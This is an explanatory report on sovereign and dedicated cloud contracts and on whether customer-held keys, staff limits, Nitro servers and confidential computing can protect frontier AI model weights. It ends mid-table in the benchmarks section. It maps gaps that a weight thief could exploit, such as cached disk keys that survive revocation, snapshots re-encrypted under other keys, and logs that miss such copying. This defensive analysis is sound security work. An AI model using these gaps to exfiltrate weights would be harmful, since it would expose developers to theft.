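# Key custody, staff, location and hardware terms in sovereign and dedicated cloud contracts, and whether they can protect frontier AI training

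## What sovereign and dedicated cloud contracts promise

Cloud computing is the renting of computers over a network from a provider, the company that runs the service and signs the contract. The computers are servers in the provider's data centers, and customers usually never see them. The largest providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, are American, so customers elsewhere have to trust both the providers' staff and the law those providers answer to. Two kinds of product are meant to reduce the need for that trust. In a sovereign cloud, the provider commits to keeping data, operations or legal control within a named country or bloc. A dedicated cloud is capacity that a provider reserves for one customer, from a single server to a whole region (a provider's group of data centers in one area) or campus.

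Many of the companies that train the largest AI models also rent machines they do not run. Their most important secret is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Providers wrote most sovereign terms for ministries, hospitals and banks. Whether the same terms would protect weights depends on what each one commits the provider to, and on what the provider can still do because it runs the machines.

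### What the provider controls

The provider's control starts with the building and its power, cooling, locks and guards, though another company, the facility operator, sometimes runs that part. Technicians install and repair the servers and network equipment inside. The provider starts, updates, monitors and repairs machines through systems called the management plane. An engineer with enough authority over those systems can push new low-level software to thousands of servers without entering the building, and so has more power than most people who work on the data center floor.

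The customer controls its own software and data, its accounts and permissions, and its choice of encryption. In the contract addendum for its European sovereign product, AWS (2025) takes responsibility for the "AWS Network", meaning the servers, networking equipment and host software within its control. It leaves the customer to configure the services properly, encrypt its data and manage access rights. The customer is therefore responsible for the loss if an intruder gets in through an account that the customer set up badly.

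### The four promises

"Sovereign" has no settled meaning, as Mustafa Isik, AWS's chief technologist for sovereign cloud, concedes in Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), a presentation that AWS sponsored. He divides the idea into data sovereignty (where data sits and who can reach it) and operational sovereignty (whether the service survives disruption, and how openly it runs). There is no official European standard either. The EU began work on a cloud certification scheme in 2020 but had not adopted it by September 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Microsoft Fabric reaches the US government cloud, with general availability from October*. A buyer therefore has to examine the specific commitments behind the label, four of which recur.

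- Customer-held keys. Providers normally store data in encrypted form. A data key encrypts the data itself, and a root key encrypts the data keys. The customer keeps the root key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. In external key management that device stays outside the provider's cloud.
- Limits on staff. The provider restricts who may run the service, by citizenship, residence, location or security clearance, or has someone watch those who do. The aim is to limit operator access: any means by which the provider's staff can read or change a customer's data or workload.
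- Data residency. The provider stores or processes specified data only in specified places.
- Exclusive hardware. No other customer's work runs on the same server, rack or site, depending on how the contract draws the boundary.

Sovereign contracts often also commit the provider to keep the service running if a country is cut off and to resist foreign demands for data.

### The products on sale in late 2026

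A provider can build a separate region and staff it locally. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, on 15 January 2026 with more than 90 services, and Amazon (2026) announced plans for smaller sites in Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal. AWS's *Design approach*, a technical paper from before the launch, describes a cloud with its own accounts, billing and identity systems, which ordinary AWS accounts cannot access. A German parent company and three German subsidiaries run the cloud. Amazon still owns the group, and Amazon employees hold three of the five seats on the advisory board that AWS set up to oversee sovereignty matters.

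The sovereign region offers a narrower range of services than an ordinary region. For example, Amazon's workplace AI product Quick was not on the region's list of services in September 2026 (Dina 2026, *Amazon Quick is now available on desktop*). That month, the region gained its first family of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download), Google's Gemma 4, in versions of up to 31 billion parameters (최 2026, *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공*). The service uses finished, public models to answer queries, which is much less demanding than training a frontier model and involves no secret weights that could be stolen.

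Microsoft mainly adds controls to its existing European data centers. In October 2026 it was rolling out Data Guardian, under which a European partner oversees Microsoft engineers' remote logins to customers' production systems (Stanciuc 2026, *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*). External key management became generally available at about the same time (Singal 2026, *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow*). Google introduced comparable controls, called Data Boundary, in 2025.

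In a third arrangement, a local company runs the cloud on an American company's technology. Microsoft calls these National Partner Clouds and describes them as independently owned and operated. One is Bleu, a joint venture of the French companies Orange and Capgemini. It reached general availability in October 2026 with several dozen services, and Clapaud (2026), in *Le cloud Bleu est là*, expected about a hundred by the end of the year. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defense group Thales, does the same with Google's technology and obtained the French state's SecNumCloud security qualification in December 2025. Delos Cloud, owned by the German software company SAP, is Bleu's German counterpart for public administration.

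Providers also offer cloud services inside the customer's own data center, though the customer does not always run them. Azure Local is the version of Microsoft's cloud that sits in a customer's data center, and *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models* (Phillips, 2026) announced support for running large models there with no outside connection. With AWS AI Factories, the customer supplies space and power while AWS installs and operates the machines. "Dedicated" capacity may also serve more than one organization. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) describes the computing capacity as being for the customer alone "or the trusted communities they choose", such as agencies across a government.

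Single-customer AI campuses are the largest dedicated clouds. They exist because AI developers need more computing power in one place than an ordinary cloud region can spare. At Abilene, Texas, the data center company Crusoe built and runs the site, Oracle is the cloud provider, and OpenAI began running training work there in 2025. The parties negotiate these contracts privately, and no provider includes sovereignty commitments as standard.

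| Product | Who runs the machines | Who writes the cloud software |
|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS staff in the EU | AWS teams worldwide |
| Microsoft's European regions with added controls | Microsoft, with a partner overseeing remote logins | Microsoft |
| Bleu | Bleu | Microsoft |
| Azure Local, disconnected | The customer | Microsoft |
| AWS AI Factories | AWS, in the customer's building | AWS |
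| Abilene campus | Oracle, in a building that Crusoe runs | Oracle |

The entries in the last column hardly vary, although those in the middle column vary a great deal. A European partner can test or delay an update, but cannot do without updates for long. AWS has partly prepared for that problem in its own sovereign region, where authorized employees who live in the EU can, in exceptional cases, use a replica of the source code to maintain the services.

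### Which documents bind

A customer's terms are spread across several documents. The provider's standard customer agreement is the base and covers matters such as payment, liability and termination. Service terms add rules for particular services. There may also be a sovereignty addendum, and large customers often have a negotiated agreement or order of their own. Most buyers first see the provider's promises in its technical documentation and marketing.

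AWS published its European Sovereign Cloud Addendum (ESCA) on 5 December 2025. Unusually for a sovereignty contract, its full text is public. It covers only accounts in the European Sovereign Cloud and excludes AWS's training courses and consulting arm. It supplements the AWS Customer Agreement, "as updated from time to time", or whatever other agreement the customer has signed with AWS. The ESCA prevails if it conflicts with that agreement, and its data processing annex prevails over the rest of the ESCA. A second annex sets security standards, which AWS may change if the overall level of security does not fall. The ESCA has no clause on damages, so what AWS owes for a breach depends on the underlying agreement.

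Some clauses are worded more strongly than others. AWS "represents and warrants" that only its defined European staff operate the service, which is about as firm as a contractual commitment can be. Its continuity commitment rests partly on a description of the cloud as "designed to operate independently and indefinitely", and a customer would find it harder to prove a breach of a commitment about design.

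The definition of "Customer Data" matters more to an AI developer than to most buyers. In the data-processing annex, which contains the duty to notify customers of security incidents and the provisions on audits, the term means personal data. Model weights are not personal data in any ordinary sense, so the express duty to report a breach probably would not cover them. The ESCA's clauses on location and staff would, because weights should count as the customer's content, a term the AWS Customer Agreement extends to computational results.

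Marketing claims usually go further than the contract. Amazon's launch announcement described a cloud "operated exclusively by EU residents". The ESCA's definition of staff covers EU residents or EU citizens, provided they are in the EU when they do the work. It would therefore allow an EU citizen who lives abroad and travels in for a shift, which is inconsistent with the announcement. The ESCA also supersedes earlier statements between the parties on the same subject. A misled buyer might still have a claim for misrepresentation, but that would give much weaker protection than a contract clause.

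A product's description can also change while its name stays the same. Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*, from 2025, said that Microsoft's own staff living in Europe would approve and monitor remote access under Data Guardian. By October 2026, an outside partner oversaw that access. AWS's technical paper planned an advisory board of four with one independent member, but AWS later appointed five members, two of them independent. Both changes arguably favor the customer, but a customer relying on those pages alone would have had little ground for complaint if the changes had been unfavorable.

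Some technical claims appear in the contract itself. AWS's service terms state that its personnel have "no technical means" to read customer content on its Nitro servers, the design behind its main computing service. Because this statement is in the contract, a customer can hold AWS to it in a way it could not with a diagram of the design.

### Inside a frontier training cluster

A training cluster consists of thousands of accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, all working on one job. The largest clusters have hundreds of thousands. Each accelerator works on a share of the training data, a share of the model, or both. After every step, which typically takes seconds, the accelerators exchange results so that they all adjust the weights in the same way. This exchange requires very fast links between chips and between racks, and a slow or broken link delays the whole job.

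The weights of a large model do not fit on one chip. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, would have two terabytes of weights, enough to fill the memory of 25 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. During training, the weights stay in working memory, spread over many machines, for weeks or months.

The weights also sit in storage. Hardware at this scale fails often. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 accelerators, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which training can resume, to storage that the whole cluster shares. A checkpoint usually includes a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages that the training method needs. Together these take about 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes for the trillion-parameter model.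 A thief who only wants to run the model needs just two terabytes of that, which would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour.

Frequent failures also mean frequent repairs, which bring in a steady flow of people and replacement parts. Several companies are involved. The chip maker supplies the accelerators and their firmware, other manufacturers supply servers and network switches, the facility operator controls physical access, and the provider runs the management plane. The AI developer often has a direct contract only with the provider, so its protection against the other companies depends on what the provider has required of them.

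### Two buyers with different fears

European governments that buy sovereign clouds worry mainly that an American authority will order an American company to hand over data or cut off the service. Singal quotes the analyst Pareekh Jain on this worry and on a proposed European law that would limit the use of American clouds for sensitive government data. Keeping the machines in the buyer's own country does not solve this problem. Ducellier (2026), in *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans Azure en local*, argues that Microsoft's on-site products improve resilience but do not reduce exposure to American law, and that Bleu remains the only sovereign option.

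This adversary makes a written demand, which goes through the provider's lawyers. Much of the ESCA addresses this kind of demand, with staff who must obey EU law and a procedure for contesting orders. The buyers are also consistent with that focus. Isik says AWS built the product for the European public sector and highly regulated industries, and the first customers included an energy company and a university hospital.

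The worst case for an AI developer is a theft of its model that it never discovers. A foreign intelligence service might break in over the network or recruit a technician who already has access. It would need only one complete copy, and no court could make it delete that copy. The law of the provider's home country may matter little to the developer. An American developer, for example, is already subject to American orders, whoever owns its servers. The developer needs to know whether any person or system at the provider could copy two terabytes without the developer noticing.

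Both buyers do want to keep the provider's staff away from the data, and AWS's newest on-site product puts both buyers in the same building. Since 2 December 2026, customers of AWS AI Factories have been able to run Claude, the AI developer Anthropic's model family, in their own data centers. Amazon tells customers that this keeps sensitive prompts on their premises, and adds that AWS meets security requirements set by Anthropic. The customer wants its data kept safe from AWS and Anthropic, while Anthropic has to protect its weights from both AWS's staff and the customer, who owns the building.

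## How customer-held keys work, and when control over them ends

An AI developer that stores weights on someone else's machines can encrypt the files and hold the key itself, so that a thief who copies a file cannot read it. This protects files that are not in use. When a training job opens a file, the provider's systems receive a key that decrypts it, and they may keep that key for a moment or for months, depending on the kind of storage. While they have it, they can read the data without using the developer's hardware security module (HSM).

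### Two layers of keys

Engineers call the pairing of data keys with a root key envelope encryption. The reason for it is practical. A 12-terabyte checkpoint could not reasonably pass through an HSM, but a data key is only 32 bytes long. AWS, in *External key stores*, gives roughly this sequence for a typical storage service:

1. To store a file, the storage service requests a new data key from the provider's key management service.
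2. The key management service returns two copies of the data key, one readable and one encrypted under the root key.
3. The storage service encrypts the file with the readable copy, destroys that copy, and stores the encrypted copy beside the file.
4. To read the file later, the storage service sends the encrypted copy back. The key management service has the root key unlock it and returns a readable data key, which decrypts the file.

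Whoever controls the root key can refuse step 4. After that step, the storage service has the data key, and the root key no longer affects what the service does with it. Some services cache the data key, meaning they keep it in memory in readable form so they can reuse it.

### Who can use the root key

Custody arrangements differ in who could make the root key unlock something without the customer's cooperation.

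| Arrangement | Where the root key is | Who can use it without the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed | The provider's HSMs | The provider |
| Customer-managed | The provider's HSMs | Anyone who can get around the access rules in the provider's software |
| Imported | The customer's HSM, with a copy in the provider's | As above, until the copy expires or the customer deletes it |
| External | The customer's HSM, outside the cloud | Anyone whose requests the customer's HSM accepts; nobody once the customer disconnects it |
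| Encryption before upload | The customer's own systems | Nobody, unless the customer decrypts the data on the provider's machines |

With a "customer-managed key", the customer usually manages the rules for using the key. In its standard key store, AWS creates the key and encrypts it under other keys that its service manages internally. The customer decides which accounts may use the key and can disable it, but AWS's software enforces those decisions.

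Microsoft's Managed HSM is a stricter version of the same arrangement. Each customer gets its own section of an HSM, and only the customer has the secrets needed to restore it from a backup. According to Microsoft, even an operator with physical access to the host cannot read the keys, because the software in front of the HSM runs in hardware-isolated memory.

AWS suggests importing a key with a very short expiry time, which may give a customer similar control to an external scheme with fewer outages. Access lapses unless the customer keeps renewing it, but until then AWS's HSMs can use the imported copy without contacting the customer.

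Google used to offer another compromise for virtual disks, in which the customer supplied the key whenever it was needed and Google did not store it (Google Cloud, *Encrypt disks with customer-supplied encryption keys*). Google stopped accepting such keys for new disks, images and snapshots on 20 July 2026 and will remove the feature a year later, according to Google Cloud's *Deprecation of customer-supplied encryption keys (CSEK) in Compute Engine*. Customers who relied on it have to copy each disk and snapshot to a new one encrypted with a key in Google's key management service.

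If a customer encrypts data before uploading it, the storage service receives only unreadable data. This suits archives and training data on their way to the cloud. It protects a checkpoint less, because the weights are created on the rented server. The developer has to encrypt them there, and must trust that machine with both the weights and the key.

An external key cannot work without the customer's hardware, but that hardware normally approves requests automatically. Comparing Managed HSM with external schemes, Microsoft points out that cloud services need the keys too often for several people to approve each routine unlocking with smart cards. The customer therefore gives a standing permission, and controls the key by setting conditions on that permission and being able to withdraw it.

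### One read request through an external scheme

AWS launched its External Key Store in November 2022, after consulting makers of hardware security modules (HSMs), such as Thales and Entrust, on the specification (AWS, 2022). *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch* (CCS Insight, 2026) lists the store among the practical controls behind the AWS European Sovereign Cloud. The customer runs a proxy, which is software that sits between AWS's key management service and the HSM. AWS's systems can reach the HSM only through this proxy.

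Suppose a training server has failed and its replacement has to load a checkpoint file from S3, AWS's main storage service for files.

1. S3 takes the encrypted data key stored with the file and sends it to AWS's key management service.
2. That service checks the caller's permissions, signs a request and sends it to the developer's proxy. The request contains the encrypted data key and the ID of the external key.
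3. The proxy checks the signature and any rules the developer has set, then passes the request to the HSM.
4. The HSM removes one layer of encryption from the data key and returns the result, which is still unreadable.
5. AWS's key management service removes a second layer with a key of its own and gives the readable data key to S3.
6. S3 decrypts the file and sends it to the server.

The rules in step 3 can be specific. AWS's *Control access to your external key store* lists the details that accompany each request, including the caller's identity, the operation and the AWS service involved. A developer could allow decryption only for requests that come from the training job's identity through S3.

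The second layer also means that neither AWS nor the customer can decrypt the data alone. AWS encrypts each data key with its own key before sending it out, so the customer never receives the readable data key. A developer that downloads its encrypted checkpoints and holds the external key still cannot open them outside AWS, and it cannot recreate the AWS key if someone deletes it. External custody lets the developer block access to the data, but a developer that wants to leave has to decrypt its data through AWS first.

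Google Cloud also uses two layers in its External Key Manager, and its systems never store the external key. A feature called Key Access Justifications can add a code to each request giving the reason for it, and the developer's key manager approves or refuses the request under rules the developer has set. Most requests come from the customer's own work or from automated systems. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, Google employees may also need the keys to resolve a support request, investigate an outage or check for abuse. The developer can refuse those requests.

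The key manager cannot refuse every request. Google Cloud warns that rejecting the codes for customer-initiated access or for Google's routine system operations makes the service unavailable. An attacker would therefore try to make a request under one of those codes, using either the developer's stolen credentials or a compromised Google system. Google supplies the code as its reason for needing the key, and the key manager cannot independently check that reason. Justifications are therefore a good control on honest staff, and on dishonest staff who have to use the normal tools.

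The feature works only with Assured Workloads, Google's product for regulated customers, and Google exempts some features of its virtual servers and disks. It controls when stored data can be brought into use, but not what happens to the data afterwards.

Azure's version works similarly. Managed HSM forwards the request to the customer's proxy, and the customer's HSM unlocks the data key. In the public preview of September 2026, Microsoft limited the scheme to protecting stored data and gave access only through a customer's account team. According to Microsoft's comparison, the data key returns to the cloud unencrypted inside a protected connection, with no equivalent of AWS's second layer. Each request also carries less information than in AWS's version. The preview specification that Eviden's *EKM (External Key Management)* follows provides a request ID, a correlation ID and the name of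 the HSM pool. Microsoft warns that the proxy may be unable to identify the service making the request.

Azure and the customer's proxy identify each other with certificates. AWS offered this as an option, but a change in Chrome's rules for certificate issuers ended it after 15 June 2026. AWS customers now rely on the signature in step 2, which AWS makes with a secret the customer has given it.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure (preview) |
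|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit for a reply | 250 ms | 150 ms | 250 ms |
| Details available for the customer's rules | Caller, key, operation, service, request ID | Reason code, if the customer has Key Access Justifications | Request ID, correlation ID, HSM pool name |
| Services covered | Those that accept customer-managed symmetric keys | More than 50 named services | Those that accept customer-managed keys from Managed HSM |

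The AWS time limit comes from HyTrust's *KeyControl Vault and AWS XKS (HYOK) Limitations*, and the Azure limit comes from Securosys' *Azure Managed HSM External Key Management*. Both companies make key management products. Google's list of supported services covers most places where a cluster keeps its files: virtual disks, snapshots, Cloud Storage and Managed Lustre (a file system built for large clusters).

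### Request rates and outages

An external HSM has to respond fast enough for the cluster. AWS recommends a network round trip of 35 milliseconds or less between its region and the customer's key manager. Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* explains that a slow reply counts as a failure, so an occasional delay can make a read or write fail instead of only slowing it down.

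A training run is likely to make the most key requests per second when it restarts. When the customer encrypts S3 files under its own key, every upload or download normally triggers a key request. AWS's *Request quotas* gives a limit of 1,800 requests a second for each external key store, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for standard keys, depending on the region. If each of 100,000 accelerators loaded its own checkpoint file after a failure, the key requests alone would take nearly a minute at 1,800 a second, or about nine seconds with 16,384 accelerators. AWS rejects requests above the limit, so the loading software has to retry them.

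That delay is tolerable, and a developer can shorten it. An account can have up to ten custom key stores in a region. The same page describes the 1,800 limit as adjustable in one place and fixed in another, so a developer should get written confirmation of which is correct. Using fewer, larger files would also help, as would reusing data keys, which AWS suggests for customers who hit the limits. Both weaken security, because each unlocked key then exposes more data and the developer's HSM records fewer requests.

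An outage is more serious. If AWS cannot reach the proxy, every key in that store becomes unusable. Google returns an error, and reads and writes in the affected services may fail. Microsoft's service guarantee extends only to its call to the customer's proxy. The cluster could keep computing during an outage but might be unable to save or load checkpoints. At Meta's rate of one failure every three hours, a one-hour outage would have roughly a one-in-four chance of coinciding with a failure, and the job could not recover until the HSM was available again.

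Google advises running at least two independent copies of the external key service, each on at least three machines, and keeping backups of the keys in several places. A customer who loses the root key loses the data permanently, because the provider cannot recover it either.

AWS and Microsoft advise most customers against external keys. AWS expects the risks to availability and speed to outweigh the security benefit for most workloads, and Microsoft recommends external keys only where a rule requires them. The providers have some interest in keeping customers on the providers' key services, but the advice has a sound technical basis. The proxy has full use of the customer's HSM, so an intruder who takes over the proxy can also unlock data keys. A developer with a weak security team could easily end up less safe than it was with Managed HSM. It mainly gains a switch that the provider cannot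 override, and whether that switch defeats a court order depends on law as well as technology.

### Revoking the key on a running cluster

Suppose a developer has a cluster the size of Meta's, stores checkpoints in S3, and has virtual disks attached to its servers. At noon it learns that an intruder may be inside AWS's network, and it disconnects its HSM.

After a customer revokes the root key, new requests to use it fail almost at once. The cluster can no longer save checkpoints to S3 or load old ones, except where a service has briefly cached a data key. An intruder who has copied encrypted files from storage but has no data keys can no longer get them decrypted, so revocation protects those files as customers expect.

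Disabling or disconnecting the root key has no immediate effect on an encrypted virtual disk that is already attached to a server. When a server attaches the disk, AWS unlocks the disk's data key and puts it in the server's Nitro hardware, which encrypts and decrypts everything that passes to and from the disk. The readable key stays there for as long as the disk is attached, according to AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* (EBS is AWS's virtual disk service). AWS removes the data key only when someone detaches the disk, and attempts to reattach it fail while the root key is unavailable, according to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*.

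Training also continues, because the weights are already in the accelerators' memory, where storage keys do not protect them. The job runs until something breaks, which on a cluster of this size would take about three hours on average. A replacement server then cannot attach the old disk or load a checkpoint from S3, so the run stops. An intruder with access to the running machines could copy the weights in a fraction of those three hours.

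To cut off access immediately, a developer must stop the job and detach the disks as well as revoke the key. AWS recommends detaching a disk before making its key unusable, but in an emergency the order probably matters less than doing both quickly, because detaching a disk removes the data key even after a revocation. The provider's management plane detaches the disks, and the developer sees only a report that this has happened, so if the intruder controls the management plane, the developer cannot be sure that the data key is gone.

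Google Cloud customers cannot use their own keys for "Local SSD" disks, which are inside the servers, according to Google Cloud's *Protect resources with Cloud KMS keys*. Google's infrastructure manages the keys for these disks and deletes those keys when the virtual machine ends. Training jobs often use such disks for data that they need quickly, and sometimes for a first copy of a checkpoint before it goes to shared storage. Disconnecting the developer's HSM therefore has no effect on a checkpoint saved there. The developer's own software can encrypt the file before writing it, but the software's key is then in the memory of the same server.

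A snapshot is a copy of a disk at one moment, and it can outlive both the disk and the server. AWS encrypts every snapshot of an encrypted disk, so after the customer revokes access to the root key, AWS cannot unlock the snapshot's data key again. But when a customer creates a new disk from a snapshot and keeps the same root key, AWS also keeps the same data key. An intruder who extracted that data key from one running server could use it to decrypt encrypted copies of the snapshot and of other disks made from it with the same root key, whatever the developer later did to the root key. If the customer chooses a different root key for the new disk, AWS generates a new data key.

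Customer-held keys also do not protect copies encrypted under other keys. On Google Cloud, a user can encrypt a snapshot of a disk under a different root key from the disk's own. Someone with stolen administrator credentials could make a snapshot under a key that the developer does not control, and it would stay readable after the developer revoked the original key. Strict limits on who may create snapshots would protect against this better than external key custody.

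Revocation is most useful at the end of a contract. The developer moves its data out, shuts down its machines and destroys its root key. The encrypted files, snapshots and backups left in the provider's storage then become unreadable, even if the provider fails to delete them. The developer still has to trust that nobody kept a data key or made a readable copy while the machines were running.

### What the customer's logs record

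With an external key, the developer has a record that the provider cannot edit. The developer's proxy and HSM can log every request to unlock a data key, with the time and any details the provider sends. Azure provides correlation IDs so that customers can match those entries with Microsoft's own logs, and the IDs appear in Securosys's published sample proxy log.

The HSM's log of key requests can reveal some thefts. If a job restarts eight times in a day and loads 16,384 files from S3 each time, the HSM should record about 131,000 requests to unlock data keys for reading. A thief who read one whole checkpoint through S3 would add another 16,384. The developer could notice the excess by comparing the log with the job's own records, but someone has to build that comparison, because few customers would spot the excess from the log alone. The comparison also becomes less sensitive if the developer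 reduces the number of key requests to save time.

Virtual disks leave much less evidence because, after a disk is attached, its server reads and writes with the cached data key and sends no further requests to the key service. AWS warns administrators on its security blog that the key for a disk in constant use can therefore appear unused for months. An HSM log would contain the same entry whether the server read the disk once or an intruder copied all of it.

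The details in the log also come from the provider. If a thief uses the developer's stolen credentials, the entry names the developer's own account. If a thief has taken over the provider's key management service, the request still appears, but the caller or the reason in the entry may be false. A thief who copies a data key from a server, or copies the decrypted weights, needs no unlock request, so the developer's HSM would record nothing.

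## Protecting weights while the cluster is training

Accelerators work on decrypted weights during training, so storage keys cannot protect weights in use. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for training a large model. The machines must therefore be designed to stop the provider's staff from accessing the weights during a run.

AWS builds its servers so that its own staff cannot log in to them, and asks customers to trust that it has done so. Confidential computing instead uses chip features to shut out whoever operates the machine, and gives the customer signed evidence to check. The customer then depends less on the provider and more on the chip makers, mainly Intel, AMD and NVIDIA.

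### Servers without an operator login

An ordinary cloud server runs a program called a hypervisor, which divides it into virtual machines for customers. An administrator who can log in to the hypervisor can usually read the memory of every virtual machine on the server. AWS removed that login in its Nitro System, which it introduced in 2017 and now uses for all its modern servers. Separate boards called Nitro Cards handle storage, networking and control, a security chip protects the firmware, and a small hypervisor does little more than divide up memory and processors. Staff maintain a server by sending it commands from a fixed list. AWS logs every command, and none of them gives staff access to customer data.

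This makes some faults harder to fix. When its engineers cannot diagnose a problem from outside, AWS works with the customer to reproduce it on separate debugging hardware. The engineers presumably have much more access to that hardware, so a developer that agrees to such a test should use dummy weights.

The May 2026 AWS service terms state that AWS staff have no technical means to read, copy or change customer content. The clause covers content on a Nitro server and on encrypted virtual disks attached to one, but not checkpoints in S3 or unencrypted disks. It applies only to "AWS personnel", so it does not cover intruders and may not cover a facility operator's technicians. Under the same terms, customers waive any right of physical access to AWS servers, so a developer cannot open a machine to check that it matches the description.

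The clause does not mention accelerators, but AWS has said in its marketing that no employee can reach data that customers send to "a machine learning (ML) accelerator or GPU" (quoted in AWSInsider, 2024). AWS lists its own Trainium and Inferentia chips and several types of GPU server as covered. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) repeats the claim for AI accelerators in general. Since the accelerators are part of the server that the customer rents, the clause probably covers weights in their memory. A developer negotiating a large contract should still ask AWS to name the accelerators and the links between them in the clause. AWS should be able to agree to this easily if its marketing is accurate.

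### How well outsiders have checked Nitro

Most of the outside evidence comes from one review. AWS hired the British security consultancy NCC Group in late 2022 to examine seven claims about Nitro, including that no employee can log in to a server, no administrative command can reach customer content, and no employee can put code directly on a server. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, upheld all seven.

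According to their report, AWS's design has no emergency procedure for switching off the protections, though many companies keep one for outages. Staff permissions expire quickly, and quotas limit how many servers one person can affect in a given period. Redford and Kuan concluded that a malicious operator could do about as much harm as a small hardware failure. That would be a nuisance to a training run but would not expose the weights.

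In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori quotes NCC Group as finding no gaps "as a matter of design". That qualification is important because Redford and Kuan worked from interviews with AWS engineers, internal documents and shared screens. They did no hands-on testing and could not confirm that the real servers match the design. They did not assess the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro Cards or the physical security of the data centers, and none of the seven claims mentions accelerators. They also gave no assurance about later changes, whether voluntary or compelled. A developer can reasonably take the review as good evidence that AWS designed Nitro to keep its staff out, but as weak evidence that a well-resourced attacker could not get in.

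AWS has since produced stronger evidence for one component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which is the part of the hypervisor that keeps virtual machines apart from each other and from AWS's operators. AWS released it in 2026 with a mathematical proof that the code enforces this separation. According to Wilson, the proof is 330,000 lines long and a computer has checked it. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof covers the operations that start, run and stop a virtual machine, and assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proof.

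The Isolation Engine is available on servers with Graviton5, a general-purpose processor that AWS designs. The proof therefore does not directly cover a GPU server built around another company's processor, and it does not show that an accelerator isolates its own memory.

### Confidential computing, from boot to key release

With confidential computing, the developer can refuse to send its keys to a machine until the machine's chips have reported what they are running. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how this works with Intel processors and NVIDIA's Blackwell generation of GPUs. Combined with a key server, the sequence is roughly as follows:

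1. The processor starts the developer's virtual machine in memory that it encrypts with a key the hypervisor never has. It also takes a measurement, a kind of fingerprint, of the software it has loaded.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode and sets up an encrypted connection with the virtual machine.
3. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed report on their own state. The developer can trace the signatures back to Intel and NVIDIA.
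4. The developer's key server, which is outside the cloud, compares the reports with the values it expects.
5. If they match, the key server sends the virtual machine the key to a checkpoint. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted connection.

Here the key goes only to a virtual machine whose memory the provider cannot read, whereas the external key schemes that providers sell leave the provider's storage service with a readable data key. NVIDIA published a similar open design in March 2026 for companies that want to run their models on other people's infrastructure. According to *NVIDIA Releases Zero-Trust AI Factory Reference Architecture* (2026), the design puts each group of containers (packaged programs) in its own isolated virtual machine, so the developer no longer has to trust the server's operating system.

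The developer still has to secure its own software and accounts. The isolation does not stop an intruder who exploits a flaw in the training software or logs in to the virtual machine with an engineer's stolen credentials, because the chips cannot distinguish that intruder from the developer. The developer also has to encrypt each checkpoint inside the virtual machine before saving it to shared storage, because anyone with access to that storage could read the weights from an unencrypted file.

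A measurement taken at startup also becomes less informative as the run goes on. In AWS's own form of attestation, the customer prepares a disk image and records a fingerprint of its entire contents. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that a server's measurements reflect its state when it first boots. If someone alters the software on disk, the measurement changes only after a restart, and an intruder who stays in working memory might never change it. In a run that lasts weeks, the developer could restart and re-check a few servers at a time, though this would lose some computing time.

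At launch, this feature covered servers with GPUs and AI chips (AWS 2025). The customer can instruct AWS's key management service to release a key only to servers with the right measurement. Documentation for the European Sovereign Cloud also describes the feature, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* suggests using it to prove to another party that nobody, including the customer's own administrators, can log in to a server. However, AWS's hardware takes the measurement and AWS's service controls the release of the key. The arrangement is therefore a strong control on the developer's staff and on outsiders, but it adds little protection against AWS itself, which the developer already has to trust when using Nitro.

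### What confidential mode costs in training time

Encryption slows training, but few people have published measurements of how much. Asad and Grunseid tested one server with two Intel processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company that benefits if the measured slowdown is small, but their method is careful and their training results are not especially favorable to confidential computing.

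They ran each job twice on the same server, with the same disks and model, changing only whether the GPUs were in confidential mode and the job was in a confidential virtual machine. They also restarted the machine between runs, after an early test without a restart had shown a 16% slowdown on a job whose real slowdown was 2%. They assumed the protections were secure and measured only the slowdown.

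Asad and Grunseid trace the cost to four "boundaries", although the last is really a feature that NVIDIA turns off:

- Data moving between the processor and a GPU. The server encrypts it, which cut the speed in one test from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes a second.
- Commands to the GPU. Each one takes about 12 microseconds longer, or about 31 on the full eight-GPU system.
- Data moving between GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection inside a server or rack. Encryption takes 11% to 18% of the bandwidth for plain copies.
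- Multicast, in which the switch between the GPUs sends the same data to several of them at once. It does not work in confidential mode, so software has to use a slower method.

The GPUs' arithmetic runs at practically full speed. Training depends most on NVLink, because the GPUs constantly exchange results. Asad and Grunseid report that these exchanges lose about 10% of their bandwidth, but in one of the two operations they timed, bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second, or nearly 16%.

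They trained two models of their own: a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every piece of text, and a mixture of experts, which uses only some of them.

| Training job | Time per step, normal | Time per step, confidential | Slowdown | Length of a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% | 102 days |
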